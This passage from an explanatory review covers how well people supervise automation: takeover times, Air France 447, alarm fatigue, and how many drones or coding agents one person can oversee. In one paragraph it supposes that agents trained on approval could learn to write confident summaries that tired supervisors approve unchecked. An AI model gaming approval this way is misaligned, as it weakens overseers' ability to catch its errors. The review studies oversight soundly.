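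Drivers also reacted faster in more urgent situations, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to how much time people need. A driver who will hit an obstacle in five seconds has to react within five seconds, so experiments with short warnings produce short takeover times. *Take over!* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

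In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control when they were ready, without time pressure. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. A car that allowed only the median would give half its drivers too little time.

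Some cars allow drivers to do other things until the car asks them to take over. Others steer and control their speed but require the driver to keep watching the road, though drivers may still look away. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on this, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

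Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, which may come before she understands what is happening. She can grab the wheel or press the brake almost by reflex, but to steer well she has to judge the car's speed and position and see how it responds to her corrections. Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

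### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, and one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit took the controls within seconds. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty-three seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

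The pilot's takeover time was good, but he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The crew mostly kept it raised, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but didn't work out what was wrong either.

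France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall. In Endsley's terms, they perceived much of what they needed, including the loss of altitude, but did not comprehend it. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of practice.

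The aircraft's design also made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. A single accident can't show how much of the crew's confusion came from relying on automation and how much from surprise, poor coordination or misleading instruments. It does show that a quick response and several minutes to think may not be enough to regain control.

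### Skill loss and AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. Someone judging an agent's plan has to understand the subject, look for evidence and keep track of what the agent has already done. A supervisor who lets the agent do such work gets less practice and so, in their view, becomes worse at overseeing the agent. A beginner may never learn these skills.

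Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't have to consider, though they don't claim to have measured it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI agents. If tired supervisors approve any plan with a confident, easily skimmed summary, developers may unintentionally train agents to write such summaries, which would make careful checking even less likely.

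They also did not measure the loss of skill, and much of the research they cite is about something else. They mention initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. Another study found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts may not show a loss of skill, because the programmers may have taken them from their first day with the agent. Some other evidence comes from personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post.

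More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or changes in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

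For AI agents, a better test would be to have people review faulty work before and after several months of using an agent, and compare them with people who had not used one. This would distinguish lost ability from shortcuts people take from the beginning.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies, including having the supervisor record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. In the database job, she would look at the two J. Silva records and decide whether they match before the agent's answer appears. This prevents the answer from influencing her and leaves a record for later review. It also takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for a sample of merges or for decisions with serious consequences.

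Planted errors can also test the supervisor. If she misses some, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that her employer give her a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling the supervisor about the planted errors might reduce this loss of trust, provided she also learns how often the agent makes real ones.

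Results from a small number of planted errors are hard to interpret, though. If a supervisor normally catches 90% of errors and her employer plants ten a week, she will miss three or more in about 7% of weeks by chance. An employer who sent her for retraining after each such week would do so three or four times a year even if her ability never declined. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge supervisors' performance.

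They also suggest moving people between tasks, or between aided and unaided versions of the same task, and having them regularly do the work without AI. To support rotation, they cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. In a flight simulation, people who took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes afterward detected more of the automation's failures than people who had left it automated throughout. The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, but a few half-hour sessions can't show whether occasional manual work preserves a skill for years.

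Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. They add that agents are improving faster than cognitive scientists can study them. The tasks do differ, but slow research doesn't show that users can't adapt.

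Better explanations and logs will help supervisors, but they won't be enough. A supervisor needs the same judgement to evaluate an explanation as to evaluate the action it explains, and a fluent but wrong explanation can increase her trust in the system. No display can make up for an exhausting shift or a supervisor who doesn't know the subject.

Another objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences can replace oversight, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical. Their reply is convincing for current agents, but if agents became far more reliable, employers would have to weigh the cost of keeping supervisors'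 skills current against the harm from failures they might almost never encounter.

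## False alarms and why operators stop responding

Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring that people do badly, as Bainbridge recommended. But if most alarms are false, an operator may respond late, ignore some of them or switch the alarm off.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate goes above 130 beats a minute. An alarm that sounds when the patient is in danger is a *hit*, and one that sounds when she is safe is a *false alarm*. If she is in danger and no alarm sounds, that is a *miss*. The *threshold* is the amount of evidence needed to set off the alarm, in this case a heart rate of 130.

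Some patients are safe at a heart rate of 140 and others are in danger at 120, so no alarm threshold can avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. Lowering the threshold to 110 reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms, and raising it to 150 does the opposite. To reduce both, a hospital needs a monitor that better distinguishes patients in danger from those who are safe, perhaps by also measuring blood pressure.

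Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared two alert thresholds. Student pilots did a manual tracking task while software warned them about aircraft that would come too close. In each condition, 46 of the 80 aircraft would do so. With the higher threshold, the simplest version of the software detected 36 of the 46 and gave 10 false alarms. With the lower threshold, it detected 42 and gave 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less readily with the lower-threshold alerts, but their accuracy and tracking improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can justify extra false alarms because misses do more harm.

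In that experiment, changing the threshold produced one additional false alarm for each additional detection. But more than half of the aircraft were dangerous. If only one in 1,000 had been, the same change would have produced about 1,350 additional false alarms for each additional detection.

### When danger is rare

The *base rate* is the share of events that are dangerous. Suppose one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 95% of dangerous events and 5% of safe ones. Among a million events, 1,000 are dangerous, and the alarm sounds for 950 of them. It also sounds for 49,950 of the 999,000 safe events. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1 in 54, are real.

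In general, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $H$ is the proportion of dangerous events that set off the alarm, and $F$ is the proportion of safe events that do. The table uses the same alarm throughout.

| Dangerous events | Real alarms per million events | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
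| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 45,000 | About 2 in 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | About 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | About 1 in 527 |

If a factory makes accidents ten times rarer, its operators hear almost as many alarms as before, but each alarm is about ten times less likely to be real. Making the alarm more sensitive barely helps. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous and the alarm also sounds for 5% of safe events, then even an alarm that caught every danger would be right only 1 time in 51. For half the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut that 5% to about 0.1%.

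At the same base rate, only about one in 19,000 events that don't trigger the alarm is dangerous. The operator can therefore safely ignore the machine when it is quiet, but she has little reason to think an alarm means danger.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, a pattern called *probability matching*, so they answered about half of the alarms when half were real. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the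 main task also had modest effects on response rates.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are real, is a poor strategy if the operator can't tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% are real. An operator who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. If she answers 75% of them at random, she is right only 62.5% of the time, because she ignores a quarter of the real alarms and still answers three-quarters of the false ones. She would do better to decide whether an average alarm is worth answering and then treat them all alike. In practice, an operator often has other information about the situation, which can give her good reason to answer some alarms and not others.

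People also respond more slowly when few alarms are real. In a 1995 study by David Getty and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slow when only 25% were.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, in which the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. When half or fewer of the alarms were real and people had no way to check them, most people ignored a substantial number. They ignored far fewer when they could check the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, although adding another task to their workload affected this result.

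### False alarms, misses and trust

Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, getting on with other work when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

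As the theory predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect alarm, but they tracked worse because they kept checking the gauge. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took about 1.7 seconds to respond to real alarms. They also tracked worse, even while the alarm was silent and they had no reason to look at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

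The comparison is not quite even, because one group heard 72 alarms and the other 8, and the sounds themselves may have been distracting. False alarms also made up a larger share of alarms here (44%) than at the lower threshold in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment (28%). The smaller share there may be why a lower threshold helped the pilots.

In one experiment, people were worse at detecting failures with an alarm that gave false alarms than with no alarm, while an alarm that missed failures made no reliable difference. Both alarms were right on 60% of trials. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon analyzed 22 studies to find the point at which an aid becomes worse than none. As Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) report in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation*, people and automation together performed better as the automation became more reliable, but did worse than people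 alone when reliability was below about 70% (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%).

The 70% threshold is only a rough guide. Onnasch and colleagues gave students a miss-prone alarm that caught 68.75% of failures. These students still monitored better than students without an alarm, but they had to pay more attention and did relatively worse on another task.

The figure is also easy to misapply when danger is rare. Reliability in such experiments is often the share of all judgements that are correct. By that measure, an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable in the base-rate example. The alarm in that example is 95% reliable, far above the threshold, although 53 of every 54 of its warnings are false.

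### Alarms in intensive care

*Alarm fatigue* occurs when people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many alarms that needed no action. The problem drew wide attention in 2010, when a patient at a prestigious US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem, approval fatigue, among people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions.

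For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Specialists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate varied from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Because 45% of the reviewed alarms came from one patient, the overall figure may not be typical. But *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports false alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% from other research.

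Many true alarms also needed no action. Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, calls for drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, and found 168 true alarms for this rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, all of them life-threatening. Including false alarms, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms signalled an episode that needed treatment.

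Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Other studies report that staff ignore alarms or turn them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts and positive effects in 14. Some hospitals disabled the alarms because earlier experience had shown that they exhausted the nurses.

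### Alerts about prescriptions

Doctors get written alerts when they prescribe a drug that may interact badly with another. A 2006 review found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are justified, because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. Clinicians might have too much information to pick out what matters, or they might become desensitised as they see the same alert over months. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

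Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused this, a clinician who went from three reminders to four would accept slightly fewer in total, since 4 × 0.7 is less than 3. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

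The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time. Acceptance fell after an early peak for just one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

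### Fatigue or sound inference

A nurse who ignores an alarm that is usually false may have stopped noticing it, or she may have correctly learned that it is probably false. Several findings fit the second explanation. Manzey and colleagues' participants ignored fewer alarms when they could check them, which suggests that they were still paying attention. A doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe for a patient learns nothing from a second alert about those drugs. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said that poor alerts caused no fatigue because staff did not rely on them.

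Operators' inferences about whether an alarm is reliable don't fully explain how they respond. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study checked the gauge even when the alarm was silent and they had good reason to trust the silence, and a nurse who doesn't hear an alarm can't have weighed the evidence for it.

Ignoring an alarm may be a mistake even if it is probably false. If 1 alarm in 54 is real and each takes a minute to check, a nurse needs 54 minutes of checking to find each real danger, which is well worth it if the danger is a cardiac arrest. But at 187 alarms a day for each bed, checking every one would take more than three hours per patient, time she would have to take from other care. She may be right to skip some alarms even while the system as a whole remains unsafe.

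Rest could help to show whether nurses stop responding because they are tired or because they have learned that the alarms are false. A break should help a tired nurse respond again, but should do little for one who has learned to ignore false alarms. She should start responding again once she has seen that more of them are real. Surveys cannot yet settle the question. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but only 70 nurses took part. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*.

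If staff stop responding because they are fatigued or desensitised, hospitals should give them breaks and vary how alerts look and sound. If staff stop responding because they have inferred that the alarms are unreliable, a new sound will help only until they learn that it is just as unreliable. In that case, designers have to increase the proportion of alarms that are real or make alarms quicker to check.

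### Reducing alarms

Adjusting alarm settings to the patient can prevent many alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular rhythm whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135, just above the hospital's alarm threshold of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour during a six-day stay. Staff could have raised the threshold to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

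A short delay can also reduce alarms. Waiting 30 seconds before reporting ventricular tachycardia would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms, but nurses would have learned of the 12 life-threatening episodes half a minute late. Better detection avoids this trade-off. The patient who produced 45% of the reviewed alarms had a weak signal in six of the seven available heart traces but an adequate one in the seventh, so software that used all seven could have avoided many false alarms.

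Designers have tried to make alarms more informative by adding a "maybe" level between silence and a full alert. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, these alarms were no better overall than simple ones.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists software that learns how each doctor responds to prescription alerts and suppresses alerts accordingly. Single-site studies have shown this is feasible. But when doctors override almost every alert, the software could learn to hide the few they should have heeded.

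Lower override rates are weak evidence that alarm reduction works. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. They would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them. The pharmacists would still save time, but the hospital would need to compare medication errors and injuries before and after the change to find out whether patients fared better.

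## How many automated processes one person can supervise

One person could deal with only so many alarms, even if every alarm were real. Someone who hands a job to an AI agent can start a second agent, and then a third, while the first one runs. Eventually one of them will require her attention while she is busy with another, and beyond some number, extra agents will spend most of their time waiting for her.

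### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Researchers who study robots describe this limit with two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a process runs acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long one contact with it takes. *Fan-out* is the number of processes one person can supervise at once without leaving any idle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula equivalent to

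$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If each agent runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise six agents, because she has time to attend to the other five while one runs. Each agent takes up 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth of her time.

Neglect time depends on the task as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a rock or a tree. It can go longer without help where there are fewer obstacles or if it moves more slowly. Moving more slowly raises its fan-out but makes the robot take longer to arrive.

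Interaction time includes the time the user spends choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it, planning what it should do next, and expressing the plan as a command. Finding out what has happened involves a delay like the resumption lag, and Olsen and Goodrich think this step probably limits fan-out the most. A more capable robot can also take longer to instruct. For example, a robot that accepts goals written in formal logic might run alone for hours, but its user could take so long to write the goals that she gains nothing.

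The more robots an operator supervises, the longer she takes to choose which one to attend to. Software can choose for her, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a wind storm, the system will keep showing him the trees in the car park.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because much of the interaction takes place in the user's head. Olsen and Goodrich suggest first measuring fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, and calculating interaction time from that. One method is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. Another is to give someone more robots than she can use and count how many are working effectively at any moment. Both methods can mislead if the task has no use for more robots. For example, if there are only two targets,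 sending nine robots is no better than sending two, however good the supervisor is.

### Adding the waiting time

The basic formula assumes that processes need attention one after another and that the person always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles. A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't realised that it needs her. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

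$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

With 10 minutes of neglect, 2 of interaction and 3 of waiting, fan-out falls from six to three.

However, the waiting time depends on how many other processes need the supervisor's attention. The table shows results from standard queueing theory, assuming that running times average 10 minutes and contacts average 2 minutes, that both vary randomly, and that the supervisor notices every request immediately.

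| Processes | Share of the supervisor's time taken up | Average wait for attention | Average number running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 45 seconds | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 minute 18 seconds | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5 minutes 12 seconds | 4.6 |

With six processes, she should expect a wait of about 3 minutes. If she cut back to three because of that wait, it would fall to 45 seconds and she would have time to spare. The corrected formula agrees with the table at four processes, where a wait of 1 minute 18 seconds gives a fan-out of almost exactly four.

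The correction also counts all waiting as time used up for the supervisor. That is reasonable when she is idle because she hasn't noticed a problem, but when a process waits in a queue, she is doing useful work on another. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as a cautious upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control, not as a prediction.

Six processes still get more done than three, since an average of four are running instead of 2.4. Whether that is worth the longer wait depends on what happens to a process while it waits. A coding agent with an unanswered question just loses time, whereas a drone may fly into range of enemy missiles. In either case, adding more than six processes gains little, because the supervisor can restart at most one every 2 minutes and each then runs for 10 minutes, so no more than five will be running on average.

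### Why queues grow near full occupation

*Utilisation* is the share of an operator's time taken up by demands for attention. It equals the rate at which demands arrive multiplied by the average time to handle one. For example, 20 demands an hour at 2 minutes each take up 40 minutes, a utilisation of 67%.

An operator with a utilisation of 95% seems to have time to spare, but she can't save an idle minute for later. If nothing arrives for five minutes and then four requests come at once, three of them have to wait. The busier she is, the less free time she has to clear such a backlog before the next one forms. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and handling times vary at random, the average wait before she starts on a request is

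$$W = s \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $s$ is the average handling time and $u$ is the utilisation. At 50% utilisation, a request waits as long as it takes to handle one. The wait is four times the handling time at 80%, nine times at 90%, and nineteen times at 95%. At 100% or more, the queue has no stable length and keeps growing.

In this model, new requests keep arriving however long the queue is. A process in the earlier table makes no further requests while it waits, so waits there grow less steeply, but more processes sit idle.

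Operators may do worse at high utilisation for reasons besides queues. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance declined significantly once utilisation passed 70%. The queueing formula doesn't change suddenly at that point, so if the threshold is real, it must come from the people or their tasks. The 70% figure is best treated as a warning sign, because ten minutes of acknowledging routine messages adds as much to utilisation as ten minutes of replanning a mission. Low utilisation isn't safe either, because people monitor poorly when little happens.

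### Alerts on a warship

With the Aegis combat system, a few seconds per alert can determine whether one operator can keep up. McFarlane and Latorella report figures from a 1996 military exercise on preventing attacks on friendly forces. One operator, the identification supervisor, had to track whether each of hundreds of radar contacts was a friend, an enemy or neutral, and received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90% of the alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds each to review and acknowledge. The rest required action, which took 30 to 60 seconds.

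These figures are enough to estimate utilisation, which McFarlane and Latorella don't calculate. At the midpoints of the two ranges, an average alert takes 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 45 = 11.25 seconds.

| Handling times | Average per alert | Utilisation | Average wait in the simple queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end (5 and 30 seconds) | 7.5 seconds | 65% | About 14 seconds |
| Midpoints (7.5 and 45 seconds) | 11.25 seconds | 98% | Over 8 minutes |
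| High end (10 and 60 seconds) | 15 seconds | 130% | The queue never clears |

At the midpoints, about 44 alerts would be waiting at any time. At the high end, each hour's alerts would take 78 minutes to handle. Acknowledging each informational alert just one second faster than at the midpoint would reduce utilisation to 90% and the average wait to less than two minutes.

The calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, and that the operator handles them one at a time in order of arrival, without skipping any or changing pace. In battle, alerts would probably come in bursts, which would make the waits longer. Perfectly even spacing would cut the eight-minute wait roughly in half. The eight minutes is also a long-run average, and if the queue started empty, waits would take many hours of constant alerts to reach it.

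The order in which the operator handles alerts matters even more. If the operator always took alerts requiring action first, those would wait about 18 seconds on average at the midpoints, while informational alerts would wait about 14 minutes. Aegis ranked its alerts by priority, but the operator could not choose among them. The window showed only the top three, and the review button always brought up the first, which might not be the one that had just set off the buzzer. This arrangement works only if the system ranks the alerts correctly.

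A real operator would not let 44 alerts pile up indefinitely. McFarlane and Latorella warn that operators under high stress might stop using the alerting tool altogether, which would end the queue but also cut the crew off from the information in the alerts.

### Supervising four drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, most of them pilots or military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator replanned when threats or targets changed. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen.

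Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule in a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. The fourth had the timeline without the suggestions, but armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

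Operators took an average of 82 seconds from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution, and drones waited in a queue for an average of 35 seconds. The longest delay, averaging 264 seconds, came when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. Operators sometimes forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. Cummings and Mitchell attribute these delays to a loss of situation awareness, which they inferred from the operators' inactivity. The 264-second average could therefore include time when an operator had seen the problem and was still thinking.

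In the busier session, including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% with automatic firing and by as much as 67% with another version of the software. The suggestions in the third version seem to have backfired. People using it spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them. In the busier session, they left drones unattended for longer than people with automatic firing did. But only three people used each version, so one unusual operator could have produced much of the difference.

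Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment can't show how performance changes as the number rises. The capacity estimates come from putting the measured delays into the formula. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The numbers vary because some vehicles needed much more attention than others, and such a wide range gives little support for any single human limit.

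Later work suggests that the standard formulas are too optimistic. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people in their study could handle. They got more accurate estimates from their own model, which distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can.

A supervisor loses time by returning to a process either too early or too late. If a process can run unattended for 10 minutes but she returns after 4, and each contact takes 2 minutes, her effective fan-out (the number of processes she can supervise) is three instead of six. If she returns after 15 minutes, the process sits idle or goes wrong for five. Software that shows when each process needs her could help with both mistakes.

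### Supervising several coding agents

Programmers now face this problem when they run several AI agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly do so, often to fill the time spent waiting for one agent to finish. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time. Participants described forgetting what they had told each agent to do, and returning to a session to find it had been stuck on a question.

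Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that works alongside ordinary coding agents. It identifies which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests which agent should do each task and in what order. It also keeps a log of each session and has a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 people from their own company, nearly all of whom had little experience running agents in parallel. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and half used ParallelPilot first. Each project consisted of six *tickets*, short descriptions of a change to make.

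| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Average time on the task | 16.33 minutes | 13.76 minutes |
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, self-rated out of seven | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, self-rated out of seven | 3.94 | 4.31 |

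People finished more work with ParallelPilot and felt better informed about when agents needed them. They also reported a greater sense of control and thought their interventions redirected the agents better, but these two increases were too small to be statistically reliable. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either. When asked which arrangement made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

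The experiment provides little evidence about the largest number of agents a person can supervise. In each project, two tickets changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only about four agents could usefully work at once. Most people using ParallelPilot also finished early, so the experiment could not measure how much more they might have done. Long and colleagues tested the planning, logging and dashboard together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They add that 20 minutes may be too short to reveal how hard it is to resume a session after a long gap.

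Participants did not have to review the code, which is a more serious limitation for judging supervision. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change in the program but did not measure how well participants understood the changes or whether they could find mistakes in them.

### Busy machines and good supervision

Reviewing code could considerably reduce a user's fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise at once. If an agent works for 10 minutes on a ticket and its user spends 2 minutes giving instructions and answering questions, her fan-out is six. If she also spends 8 minutes reading the code it wrote, the interaction time rises to 10 minutes and her fan-out falls to two, a third of what it would be if she skipped the review.

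Fan-out therefore measures how many machines a person can keep busy. It measures good supervision only if "acceptable" running includes doing the job correctly. Olsen and Goodrich recognise part of this problem. In their example, a robot moving quickly towards its target may be about to enter a dead end, so it seems effective until it has to turn back. A person who sees the whole map might step in early, which would shorten the measured neglect time even though she was supervising well.

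An agent merging customer records can make a mistake without showing any sign of trouble. It may run for 10 minutes without asking a question, but merge the records of two different people named J. Silva after 3 minutes. If a run is acceptable only while it has no uncorrected mistakes, the agent's neglect time in that run was 3 minutes, and with 2-minute contacts the formula gives a fan-out of 2.5. But the user can't discover the mistake without checking the records, and the more agents she runs, the less time she has to check. Some systems also take individual actions too fast for anyone to review, so one person may be unable to supervise even one of them.

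A tool that makes it easier to keep agents busy could weaken checking. One participant in Long and colleagues' study said that with ParallelPilot they tended to keep moving forward, ask fewer follow-up questions and inspect the work less deeply. Others said that reconstructing each agent's progress by hand had helped them remember it. Only a few people made these comments, and the researchers did not test whether they missed more errors as a result.

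To find out how many agents someone can supervise well, researchers could plant mistakes in the agents' work and give the same person two, four and six agents on different days. They would count both the mistakes she caught and the tickets she finished. If she finished more tickets with six agents but caught a smaller share of the mistakes, her employer would have to decide whether the extra output was worth the missed mistakes.

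## Systems that act faster than a person can review

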